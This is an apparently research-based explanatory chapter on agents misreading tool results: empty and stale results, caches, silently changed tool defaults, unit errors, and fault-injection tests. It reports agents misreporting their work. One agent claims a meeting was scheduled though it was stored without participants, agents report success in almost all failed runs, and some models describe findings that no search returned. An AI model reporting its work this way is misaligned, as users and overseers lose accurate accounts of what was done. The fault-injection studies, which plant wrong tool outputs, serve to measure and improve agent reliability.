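An empty result looks like the most visible gap of all, but it can also be a correct and complete answer. If the catalogue returns no liver samples, there are three possible reasons:

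| Meaning | What may have happened | What the agent can truthfully report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing exists | The institute has no liver samples | There are none |
| Nothing was found | The service looked for the exact word "hepatic", or searched only some of the records | This search found none |
| The search did not run | The database was offline and the wrapper returned an empty list | The catalogue could not be checked |

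Tools often wrongly report that something is missing because they searched only part of the data. The Pilsudski Institute's tool for searching within a document read only the first 1,000,000 characters of each field, but when it found nothing, it still reported that it had "Searched the FULL text". Fourteen documents had transcripts longer than that, and in seven of them Jeffries found words that first appeared beyond the limit. He also found a tool in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent system, that searched only the recent message history and reported older messages as not found. A blank reply can also mean that a request never took effect. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* includes such replies in its list of tool outcomes from business software, where they typically come from using the wrong type of web request.

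How agents interpret an empty result depends on the message returned with it. In Jeffries's test, all 120 answers based on the "FULL text" message made a false claim about what the document contained. This is unsurprising because the message also said that the agent could report the word as absent from the transcript. When a corrected message gave the limit and warned against this conclusion, only 8% of answers made a false claim. Sethi and colleagues used a less leading reply, which contained no data, only a note that the query had returned no rows. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dishonestly in 8.1% of these cases, for example by treating the missing value as zero, but never did so when the tool reported a server error or timeout.

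Search engines usually return their best matches even if none is relevant, so an agent may never see an empty list. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) compares these irrelevant matches with an empty list and with a short explanation that the search found nothing reliable. The researchers took 557 questions and removed every passage containing the answer from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The figures below show how often the agent admitted that it didn't know, on each of the two question sets.

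| Model | Irrelevant passages | Empty list | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15% and 12% | 86% and 97% | 91% and 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% and 41% | 25% and 72% | 34% and 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1% and 2% | 2% and 3% | 2% and 4% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory. With the explanation, they answered 39% of the questions correctly without any supporting passage, but they answered a similar share or more incorrectly. Memory is a reasonable fallback for facts in Wikipedia but useless for a private catalogue. Search-R1, a smaller model trained to search, almost never responded that it didn't know the answer. In 72% of its wrong answers after the explanation, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

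In this experiment the index did not contain the answer, so the agents that trusted the empty list were right to do so. Trusting an empty result is a mistake when a badly worded query caused it. The people search that Li and colleagues tested returned no results because the query used a term the service didn't use, not because there were no vice presidents.

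## Stale data

A tool result can be complete and correctly filtered but still out of date. In the catalogue example, the service counted 28 human liver samples instead of 30 because it searched an old copy of the catalogue, made before the institute added the last two. An agent can end up relying on old data in four ways:

| Source of the old value | In the catalogue example | What would give the current value |
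|---|---|---|
| A cache, which stores replies to reuse them | Someone asked the same question this morning, and the wrapper sends the stored reply | A call that bypasses the cache |
| An index or copy built earlier | The service searches a copy made last week | A new copy |
| The agent's own context | The agent counted the samples on Monday, and the user asks again on Thursday | A second call |
| A change between decision and action | The agent plans a Friday study around 30 samples, and on Wednesday someone uses two | A check just before the study |

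A stale result from a cache or an old index is already wrong when the agent receives it. Other results are correct on arrival but become outdated while they remain in the agent's context, or after the agent has used them to make a decision. Better data from the tool would not prevent the errors that follow in these later cases, because the tool made no mistake.

### Time-to-live

Most caches use a timer to decide when to replace a value. *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications* (Mao, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) describes how these timers work. When the cache stores a value, it starts a timer for the value's time-to-live (TTL), typically minutes to hours. Until the TTL ends, the cache answers every matching request with the stored value. Then it either fetches a new value or deletes the old one, so that the next request goes to the source. Timers are popular because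 they require little coordination between the cache and the source. But if the value changes at the source one second after the cache stores it, the cache will serve the old value for the rest of the TTL.

*HTTP Caching*, the web's caching standard, by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, calls a response "fresh" if its age is below a set lifetime and "stale" if it is above. Either kind of response can be right or wrong. The service normally sets the lifetime based on how soon its operator expects the data to change. If it sets none, the cache may estimate one, for example from the date of the last change. A cache that reuses a response without checking it must state the response's age in a header, but the agent sees this only if the wrapper passes it on.

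TTLs can also add up. If a service searches a copy of its data that it refreshes every hour, and a wrapper stores the service's replies for another hour, the agent may receive a value that is almost two hours old.

### How often a cached value is stale

A simple model gives a rough idea of how many cached values are stale. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, used it to study how search engines should refresh their copies of web pages. Suppose that changes to a value arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that no change has occurred after $a$ hours is $e^{-\lambda a}$, so a value of age $a$ is stale with probability

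$$1 - e^{-\lambda a}$$

If the cache refreshes the value every $T$ hours and requests come at any time in between, the ages of the values it serves are spread evenly from 0 to $T$. The average probability of a stale value is then

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(1 - e^{-\lambda a}\right) da \;=\; 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

For a value that changes once every ten hours on average ($\lambda = 0.1$), this gives:

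| TTL | Refreshes per day | Stale on average | Stale just before a refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 5 hours | 4.8 | 21% | 39% |
| 10 hours | 2.4 | 37% | 63% |
| 24 hours | 1 | 62% | 91% |

When the TTL $T$ is short compared with the time between changes, the average share of stale values is close to $\lambda T/2$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of changes. Halving the TTL then roughly halves that share but doubles the number of refreshes.

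The model assumes that changes are independent and come at a constant average rate. Cho and Garcia-Molina followed 270 websites for more than four months and found that this describes web pages well. But many facts change in bursts, as flight times do during a storm. The second formula also assumes that the timing of requests is unrelated to the timing of changes. If people mostly look up a flight when its times are changing, more of their answers will be stale than the formula predicts. The share of stale answers will be lower if the cache waits for a request before it replaces an expired value, because that request gets the current value. The model also counts a value as stale after any change, even if a second change restores it, as when someone books a room and then cancels.

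Cho and Garcia-Molina point out that refreshing the items that change most often more frequently is not always best. According to the formula, an item that changes 100 times a day is up to date only 1% of the time with one refresh a day and 2% with two. For an item that changes once a day, the second refresh raises the figure from 63% to 79%.

### What caching saves

Operators accept some staleness because tool calls take time and cost money. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 40% of tool calls in a set of film recommendation tasks repeated earlier ones. It puts the price of web searches at about $5 per 1,000 and the wait at 0.7 to 2 seconds each. The paper's cache cut the average time per task from 16.2 to 10.7 seconds when it was large enough to hold every result.

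In one caching system, a language model estimates how long each result will stay valid, known as its time to live (TTL). The suggested TTLs are an hour for static knowledge, five minutes for computed results and one minute for real-time data. The cache doesn't store anything with a TTL of a minute or less, so by default real-time data always comes from the source. The model estimated the TTL correctly for 92% of 50 test requests. If it mistakes a share price for static knowledge, the cache may serve the same price for an hour.

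Zhai and colleagues report the cache's speed, cost and rate of reuse, but not how many answers were stale. Their tasks, which involved films and facts from Wikipedia, would probably have produced few stale answers. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) defines a stale error rate as the share of reused results whose web page has changed since the cache stored it. This rate can overstate the harm, since a page may change without affecting the answer.

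Some caches also reuse an answer when the new question only resembles an old one. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of two questions with nearly identical wording but unrelated answers, one about the efficiency sensors of Chiller 6, an industrial cooling machine, and the other about those of Chiller 9. A cache like this can return an answer that is both out of date and about the wrong machine.

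### Refresh schedules

The formula depends on the interval between refreshes, not on when the cache was first built. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tested this on an agent that answers questions about a company's software licences. A program simulates the company day by day as staff join and leave, licences change hands and prices change. It records every change in a ledger that the agent can't see, and the benchmark uses this ledger to work out the correct answer for any date. The agent uses some live data and some cached copies. The system refreshes the copies daily for licence assignments and staff status, weekly for prices and every 30 days for contract terms.

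The benchmark uses the ledger to separate stale answers from answers that were never right. For each wrong answer, it finds when the data the agent used was last refreshed, taking the earliest date if the agent used several kinds of data. It then works out the correct answer for that date. If the agent's answer matches, the benchmark counts a freshness error, and otherwise a reasoning error. In the catalogue example, an answer of 28 would be a freshness error if the catalogue held 28 such samples at the last refresh, but a reasoning error if it held 29.

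The agent answered 180 questions under each of four conditions, with these numbers of freshness errors:

| | Cache built 1 day earlier | Cache built 28 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refreshes on | 7 | 4 |
| Scheduled refreshes off | 7 | 45 |

In a separate run with refreshes on, a cache built 14 days earlier also led to 4 errors, so the age of the cache made no clear difference with regular refreshes. This follows almost directly from the set-up, since a copy refreshed every day is never much more than a day old. Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick had intended cache age to be their main variable, and they call that choice a design error that other benchmarks are likely to repeat. They recommend varying the TTLs instead, but have not yet done so.

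The errors also depended on how fast the data changed. With refreshes on, 14 of the 15 errors across the three cache ages came from prices. With refreshes off, the 28-day cache led to 20 errors from prices, 15 from staff status and 10 from licence assignments. Contract terms were 29 days old in both 28-day runs but caused no errors, because contracts rarely changed. This fits the formula, in which the stale share depends only on $\lambda T$.

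The benchmark probably misses some stale answers. At 28 days, switching off refreshes left the agent with 51 fewer correct answers but only 41 more freshness errors. Some of the other ten answers may have combined old copies with live data, giving a total that was not correct on any date. The benchmark would count these as reasoning errors. The study also used only one model and synthetic data, and the researchers set some rates of change by judgement. Its counts therefore don't show how often agents in real companies give stale answers.

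### Old results in the agent's context

Even if every cache is up to date, an agent may answer from a result that it fetched hours or days earlier. Earlier results normally stay in the prompt, but the prompt may not show when they arrived or how much time has passed since. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models know when to call a tool again. They wrote and generated 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, each ending with a question that the model could answer from an earlier result or by making a new call. Each conversation came in three versions, which differed only in the time before the last question. The average gaps depended on how fast the data changes:

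| Data | Examples | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes slowly | Regulations, patents | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Changes now and then | Hotel rooms, trail conditions | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Changes quickly | Share prices, live auctions | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged each version. They chose between answering directly and calling the tool, and could also say they were unsure but leaned one way. Cheng and colleagues kept only the 3,016 of 5,592 versions where people clearly preferred one action. People preferred a new tool call in 1,112 of these and a direct answer in 1,904.

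A model's score is the average of how often it calls the tool when people would and how often it answers directly when people would. Guessing or always calling the tool gives 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%, which is unsurprising because the three versions of a conversation then look identical. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%.

Timestamps made most models call tools more often, including where people thought a new call unnecessary. The models also made more calls in longer conversations, regardless of how much time had passed. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases. Stating the elapsed time did not improve scores for most models and improved the rest by at most 4 percentage points, so the problem does not seem to be arithmetic.

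A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Adding example rules about when to call a tool again helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially, but most other models hardly improved. Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues trained five small open models on people's choices in 50 of the scenarios, and all five improved greatly on the other 26.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for current ones. The benchmark also measures agreement with people's expectations, not whether the data had changed. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tests somewhat newer models on a different kind of old information, commands that worked earlier in a task and then stop working. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 called such commands 2.33 times per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. Some of these calls may be unavoidable if an agent can discover the change only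 by trying the old command.

Agents have similar trouble with old information from users. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant should stop suggesting the bike. The best model tested handled 55.2% of such questions correctly. A timestamp would help less here, because the assistant has to work out that one fact undermines another.

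### Changes between decision and action

An agent may also check a fact, make a sound decision and act on it hours later, when the fact no longer holds. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives an example. At 13:05 an assistant picks a restaurant for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the grid operator announces work at a substation that will cut power from 19:50. The restaurant will lose power, but the notice names only the substation.

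They divide the age of a fact at the time of action into the time from the last check to the decision, $\Delta_{\text{fresh}}$, and the time from the decision to the action, $\Delta_{\text{act}}$. With random changes at rate $\lambda$, as in the cache model, the chance that the fact still holds is

$$e^{-\lambda(\Delta_{\text{fresh}} + \Delta_{\text{act}})} \;\le\; e^{-\lambda \Delta_{\text{act}}}$$

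The right-hand side is an upper bound that checking before the decision cannot raise. At $\lambda = 0.1$ per hour, a fact that the agent checks when it decides has a 61% chance of still holding five hours later. If the decision depends on three such facts that change independently, the chance that all three still hold is 22%.

To reduce the remaining risk, the agent needs information from after the decision. Merimi and colleagues store each decision in a ledger with the facts it depends on, and a search program matches new notices to the decisions they seem to affect. They tested this on invented decisions and news. In the hardest version, half of the 128 decisions needed to change, and some of the decisive notices referred to the chosen option only indirectly.

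| What the program compares notices with | Decisive notices delivered | Correct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Correct, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no notices sent) | None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| The decision and its stated reasons | 62% | 78.9% | 55.5% |
| The same, plus all background facts | 100% | 93.0% | 54.7% |
| The same, plus a list of events to watch for | 92% | 91.4% | 61.7% |

The third row adds background facts to the decision text, and the fourth adds a list Claude wrote at the time of the decision. The 50% without notices is by design, because half of the decisions should stand. When a decisive notice arrived, the models changed their choice in 91% to 100% of cases, so for Claude the main difficulty was getting the notice to the right decision. Ministral 8B often changed its choice for no good reason. Even when it received only notices related to the decision, it abandoned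 every plan whose disruption would be over before the activity began.

Real news is messier than these invented notices, and real plans may have several stages. Still, the indirect notices show the limits of a simpler remedy, repeating the original lookup just before acting. In the restaurant example, a second lookup would reveal the power cut only if somebody had updated the restaurant's listing.

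### Why consistency checks miss an old copy

Suppose the agent doubts the count of 28 and asks the same service for related counts. The old copy holds 118 human samples, of which 28 are from the liver and 90 from other organs. The numbers add up because they all match last week's catalogue.

An invariant is a property that every correct result must have, such as this sum. A complete but outdated copy satisfies every invariant, so it passes the count test that Dip and colleagues use. Even a second tool returns 28 if it reads the same copy.

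A mixture of old and new data is easier to detect. If the total comes from the live catalogue, the agent gets 120 human samples, which doesn't match 28 plus 90. But this mismatch doesn't prove that any of the data is stale, because live counts can also disagree if somebody adds samples between two calls.

If all the counts come from the same old copy, only a newer source or a timestamp can reveal the problem. The timestamp must give the date of the data, not the date of the reply. The HTTP standard measures a response's age from when the service generated or last confirmed it, so a service that has just counted the samples in last week's copy sends a new response with an old number. Even the date of the data doesn't show whether the number is still correct. In ChurnBench's 28-day run with refreshes on, five-day-old prices caused four errors, while 29-day-old contract terms caused none.

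A count of expired TTLs can also be misleading. In ChurnBench, it was zero both with refreshes on, because the system renewed every copy in time, and with refreshes off, because the software had stopped checking. Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick recommend instead recording when each kind of data was last refreshed.

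## Changed schemas, defaults and units

An agent can misread up-to-date data when its information about the tool is old. In the catalogue example, the count of 41 was correct under the new definition of "liver", but the agent and the user were still using the old one.

### Which changes cause an error

Some changes to a tool make old calls fail, so the agent at least learns that something has changed. Others let the same call succeed with a different meaning. The agent may then learn of the change only from the tool's description. Here are some changes that the catalogue's owners could make:

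| Change | Result of the old call | Does the new description show it? |
|---|---|---|
| They remove the search tool | An error | Yes |
| They make a new field compulsory | An error | Yes |
| They rename the `tissue` filter `organ`, and the service ignores unknown names | 120 instead of 30 | Yes |
| Searches that don't mention storage now cover only frozen samples | 18 instead of 30 | Only if it lists defaults |
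| They widen the "liver" field | 41 instead of 30 | Only if it defines the field |
| They switch weights from milligrams to micrograms | Weights 1,000 times as large | Only if it states units |
| They start counting samples that researchers have used up | More than 30 | Probably not |

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts programming language updates that remove a function, which raises an error, with updates after which every call succeeds but the result differs. For example, a newer `sum()` function adds decimal numbers more accurately, so its totals may no longer match those in a company's old ledgers.

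They also studied how to check programs that a language model has repaired after such an update. A check on typical inputs passed 41% of the possible wrong repairs, because typical inputs rarely touch the behaviour that changed. Adding one unusual input, based on the release note, cut this to 6.5%. The extra input helped less when GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest model they tested, wrote whole programs. Few of its programs were wrong, but of the wrong ones that ran cleanly, 71% passed the check on typical inputs and 48% still passed with the extra input.

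### GitHub's changed default

Agents can create repositories through GitHub's MCP server with the `create_repository` tool, which has an optional field called `private`. If a call omits this field, version 1.3 creates a public repository, while version 1.4 creates a private one. GitHub states the new default in its documentation for version 1.4.

For most users this update is an improvement, since a repository that is private by mistake exposes nothing. The danger is a call that a model writes for version 1.4 but that runs on version 1.3. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, show how this can happen:

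1. The harness gives the model the description from version 1.4, under which a missing `private` field means private.
2. The user wants a private repository, so the model writes a call with only a name. This is correct.
3. The harness holds the call until the user approves it. Meanwhile, the server's operator goes back to version 1.3.
4. Version 1.3 receives the same call and creates a public repository.

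A tool's default can change while a call waits for the user's permission, and the call the user approved then runs with the new default. An MCP call doesn't include the version of the tool description that the model read, so the server can't detect that the model relied on an old one. MCP servers can announce that their tools have changed, but this doesn't alter a call that the model has already written. Kim and Kang tested this with an invented tool whose default changed while calls were waiting for permission. The server announced the change, but all 12 calls still ran with the new default.

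The same mix-up can happen during a gradual update, when some machines run the old version and some the new. Kim and Kang put two machines running each version behind a program that distributed calls at random. Every call that a model wrote for version 1.4 but that went to version 1.3 requested a public repository. They recorded the requests locally, so no real repositories were exposed. They found a similar reversal between two test releases of Microsoft's Azure server, where leaving out one field disabled public network access in the newer release and enabled it in the older one. These experiments show that the fault can occur with real software, but not how often it does.

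Writing `private: true` in the call avoids the problem, because both versions of GitHub's server interpret it the same way. Setting a value explicitly protects against a changed default, but not against a change in what the value means.

### Changes behind an identical description

Kim and Kang also found cases in which a tool's behavior changed between versions but the relevant description stayed the same. For example, DBHub, an MCP server for databases, has a read-only mode that should prevent changes to the data. In version 0.22.2, one call changed the database even in this mode. Version 0.22.6 rejected the same call with an error in all five trials.

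The newer version fixed a bug, so updating makes this fault visible and reverting hides it again. A tool's behaviour can also depend on where the call arrives. In another test, a model connected to OpenClaw and asked for a list of tasks in an empty session. Before the call ran, the connection dropped and resumed in a different session. In all three trials, the reply correctly listed a task from that session instead of reporting that the original session was empty.

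### Replaying recorded calls

If the description doesn't reveal a change, an agent can still call the tool again and compare the replies. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a program that does this. It generates test calls that fit the tool's input rules and stores the replies as a reference. Later it sends the same calls again and scores the difference from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different), ignoring fields that normally vary, such as timestamps.

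They tried this on 59 read-only tools from 16 public MCP servers, each fixed at an exact version. At the start they sent every test call three times, to measure how much a tool's replies varied anyway. They then replayed the calls 11 times over eleven weeks and counted a tool as drifting only if its replies changed by more than this normal variation. Seven tools drifted, although no server's version number had changed:

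| Tools | What changed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecast and air quality | The weather |
| A tool that recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation | The recommendations, with a score of 0.10 after one day and 1.00 after 55 | Something in the online service it queries |
| Two file tools and a demonstration tool | The wording of error messages | A reinstallation, which probably brought in a different version of a supporting library |

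This shows that a fixed version number doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour, but none of the seven is a proven silent tool fault. The weather reports were presumably right, the changed error messages were still error messages, and new recommendations may be as good as the old ones. The count could also miss real changes. Eighteen of the 59 tools returned only errors, so the replay never tested their normal results. (Three more tools changed only because of the test set-up, for example after a folder on the researchers' machine got a new name, and the count of seven leaves them out.)

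To decide whether a tool still matches its reference, ProbeID needs a threshold. In one version, it accepts the tool if the share of replies that differ is at most

$$s + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $s$ is the tool's normal variation, $m$ is the number of test calls and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, set at 5%. The square root is an allowance for chance, equal to 0.06 with 512 test calls, 0.24 with 32 and 1.36 with one. The share can't exceed 1, so a tool with only one test call passes whatever it returns. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues applied this rule to the last replay, it rejected only three of the seven drifting tools. Of the other four, three passed because they had only one test call, and one because its replies had always varied widely.

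Replay is unsuitable for a weather tool, however many test calls it uses. A correct forecast should differ from the one eleven weeks ago, so replay would flag it as a fault, but it would pass a broken tool that kept returning the old forecast. Leaving the forecast out of the comparison prevents the false alarms, but then replay can't detect a wrong forecast.

Replay also misses any change that the test calls don't reach. In a separate experiment with 16 agent tasks, the researchers replaced four servers for calculation and unit conversion with copies that had the same descriptions but returned some wrong values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without ProbeID, and in 9 with ProbeID and up to 512 test calls per tool. The remaining errors came from two tools, one of which calculated a property of a stored table of numbers. The test calls for that tool named tables that nobody had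 stored, so the original and the copy both returned a message that the table didn't exist. The benchmark's own success rate stayed at 100% throughout, despite the wrong values.

### Performance as servers evolve

Tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

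To measure the effect on agents, Liu and colleagues had a language model edit the code of 123 servers over several rounds, imitating common kinds of update. Agents based on 12 models then attempted 201 tasks on the original and edited servers, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. These are the average scores for four of the models:

| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds of edits | After 5 rounds |
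|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Adding tools, combining them and rewriting their descriptions lowered scores the most, while removing tools or parameters made little difference.

This is only indirect evidence about silent faults. The edits were meant to keep existing functions working, most of them appeared in the descriptions, and the agents had not learned to use the earlier versions. Scores may also have fallen because the tasks suit the tools they were based on. They fell again, by 4% to 12%, when Liu and colleagues replaced current servers with older real versions, although this reverses the order of an update.

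One of their examples does resemble a silent fault. An agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original description, it searched by city and found all the trains. The edited description mentioned a tool for looking up station codes, so the agent searched between just one station in each city. The search worked correctly, but the list of trains was incomplete.

### Agents that remember the old version

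Giving GPT-5.4 a memory module raised its score on the most heavily edited servers from 6.24 to 6.71. But memory can also do harm if it preserves a tool call that no longer works. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 12,624 runs with six models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026.

In one experiment, a calendar, a task list and a mail service each had two versions that differed in one detail. One version of the calendar stored the people at a meeting under `attendees`, and the other under `guests`. Both versions replied "accepted" to calls written for the other version, but ignored the field they didn't know. In one run, an agent scheduled a meeting with `attendees`, and then the service switched to `guests`. The agent received a new description that listed `guests`, but it used `attendees` again for the next meeting. The service stored that meeting without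 participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event.

Each agent did the final task in one of three situations: without having used the service before, after a task on the same version, or after a task on the other version. The table shows how often the final task succeeded.

| What changed, and where the agent could find out | No experience | Current experience | Outdated experience |
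|---|---|---|---|
| A field or value, listed in the tool's description | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| A field or value, explained only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| The meaning of a number, explained only in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| The meaning of a number, not explained anywhere | 63% | 100% | 23% |

In the last row, the agents with current experience knew the meaning because the user had stated it in the earlier task. Outdated knowledge of the same kind made agents do worse than those with no experience. When the documentation was complete, agents with outdated experience reported success at the end of 347 of their 348 failed runs.

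The agents failed mainly because they stopped checking. At most 6% of those with experience searched the documentation before making a change. One agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the description but used it anyway because it had worked before. More experience led to more failures, with success falling from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. Keeping notes in a memory file instead of the full conversation reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

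Agents with memory may still react to a change. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested 20 models with stored experience. The agents averaged 12.7 rounds of tool calls on the first task affected by a change, up from 10.7 per task on the three tasks before it. Some of these calls only searched the agents' own records, so the increase doesn't show that the agents checked the changed tool.

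Xu and colleagues then tried several remedies for outdated experience. A dash means that they did not report a result.

| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| A notice that the service has been updated | 50% | – |
| A standing instruction to read the documentation first | 29% | – |
| The same instruction next to the user's request | 99% | 25% |
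| An instruction to read back the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |
| A service that returns the stored result after each change | 79% | – |

Telling agents to read the documentation worked only when the instruction was next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Reading back the result was more reliable because it didn't depend on the documentation, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. Some agents read back the result without being told to. In runs where the tool's description or documentation explained the change, 97 agents made an outdated call and then read back the result, and 94 of them corrected the mistake. Another 184 made an outdated call and didn't read back the result, and 183 of them failed.

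The services were small and each changed in only one way, so the percentages may not carry over to real tools. The models also varied greatly. Qwen3.8-Flash read back every change and almost always recovered, while MiniMax-M3 almost never did either.

### Numbers without units

A measured quantity consists of a number and a unit, but many tools return only the number. If a catalogue of tissue samples switches from milligrams to micrograms, a 250 mg sample appears as 250,000. An agent that still assumes milligrams would read this as 250 grams, and might notice that this is far too much for a tissue sample. But if a price switches from dollars to euros, the new number usually looks just as plausible as the old one.

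As with an old copy of the catalogue, checking that the numbers add up doesn't help. If the weights of the liver samples ($a$) and the other samples ($b$) add up to the total ($c$), they still do when every number grows by the same factor $k$:

$$a + b = c \;\Rightarrow\; ka + kb = kc$$

To find the error, the agent needs the unit itself or another measurement whose unit it knows.

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a unit error. The spacecraft fired small thrusters on its way to Mars, and each firing slightly altered its course. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing, which is force multiplied by time, in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software read the numbers as newton seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton seconds, so the software underestimated each impulse by a factor of 4.45. The errors added up, and the orbiter flew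 too low over Mars to survive.

Numeric codes have the same weakness. Xu and colleagues point out that day 0 is Monday in one standard Python function but Sunday in JavaScript. In the interfaces to Todoist, a to-do list service, priority 1 is the highest in some places and the lowest in others.

Few experiments test unit errors in agents. Xu and colleagues included one, in which the calendar took the length of a meeting in either minutes or seconds but its documentation didn't say which. Agents without experience always succeeded when the unit was minutes, but only 17% of the time when it was seconds, which suggests that they assumed minutes. Agents with experience of the other unit succeeded in 15% of runs. Telling them to read the documentation made no real difference (14%), but telling them to read back the stored meeting raised success to 56%. The calendar displayed lengths in minutes,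 so an agent that sent 60 for an hour-long meeting could see that it had booked one minute. This experiment tested the numbers that agents send. The Mars Climate Orbiter failed because software misread a number it received, and tests of agents in that situation appear to be even rarer.

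## How often agents accept wrong results

Researchers use fault injection to measure how often agents accept wrong results. They replace a correct tool result with a wrong one and check whether the agent's final answer relies on it. Because they chose the wrong value, they can recognise it in the answer.

### The broken calculator

Sun and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in 2024. They generated 300 equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and showed each one to a language model with a calculator output that they had corrupted in one of three ways. If the correct answer was 25, the output might have a changed digit (21), an extra digit (205) or the wrong sign (−25).

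With the broken calculator, the models' accuracy was up to 47% lower than with no calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it. Every kind of corruption greatly reduced every model's accuracy, except that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 coped with answers that had the wrong sign.

The models were better at judging whether the calculator's output was correct than at answering correctly when it was wrong. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 answered only 23% of the equations correctly. When Sun and colleagues asked it only to accept or reject outputs, half of which were correct, it was right 79% of the time. The models rejected outputs based more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the error. For example, 119 differs from 123 by two characters, while −123 differs by only one despite being a much larger error. They also missed far more errors in answers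 above a million.

All five models are long outdated. They also never called the calculator, because the prompt already included its output. The experiment therefore tested how models read a result rather than how agents work with a tool.

### Fourteen models and three tools

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models that called the tools themselves. In the first task, the agents wrote their own web searches to answer 418 factual questions, and another language model rewrote the results to support a wrong answer that the researchers had chosen in advance. In the second, the agents summarised 45 papers and novels and could call a sub-agent, a separate model that reports back on one document. In the third, they ran code to do 300 calculations, and a program multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor. In half of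 the calculations, the program also flipped the sign.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent received the planted value and used it in its final answer. The override rate is the same share, but only for questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. These are the averages over the 14 models:

| Tool | Planted fault | Adoption rate | Override rate |
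|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor for the current one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search | An invented name or an absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search | The answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim in place of a main one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim added to a correct summary | 27.3% | 19.9% |
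| Code | Numbers off by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code | Numbers off by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

A high adoption rate is not always a sign of bad judgement, because an agent that looks up something it doesn't know has no knowledge to check the result against. The override rate mostly avoids this problem by measuring how often agents abandon correct answers they already knew. For example, all 14 models know that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered search results.

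The search test was harsher than most real faults because the researchers removed the correct answer from every result, so an agent that searched again found the same false claim on other websites. The faults in the code test were easier to expose because the program changed every number in the output. An agent could have detected this by printing one of its own inputs and comparing the output with the original.

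The highest rates come from an additional test with multiple-choice questions about long texts. The agents couldn't read the texts, only a sub-agent's report with one decisive sentence changed. They chose the answer that the report wrongly supported 94.7% of the time, and the override rate was 91.9%. But without the report they got only 40.3% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of the answers counted as known were therefore probably lucky guesses, and an agent can reasonably prefer a report on the text to a guess.

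### Which wrong results agents accept

Agents accepted invented names and absurd numbers about three times as often as they accepted answers to unrelated questions. One likely reason is that an invented name is at least the right type of answer. If the question asks for a German chancellor, "Teslan Fengrave" is more plausible than "11".

In the code test, agents adopted 56.3% of slightly wrong numbers (those off by a factor of up to 2) when the sign was right and 14.7% when it was reversed. The average of 35.5% therefore understates the danger of ordinary faults, since a stale price or an inflated count rarely has the wrong sign.

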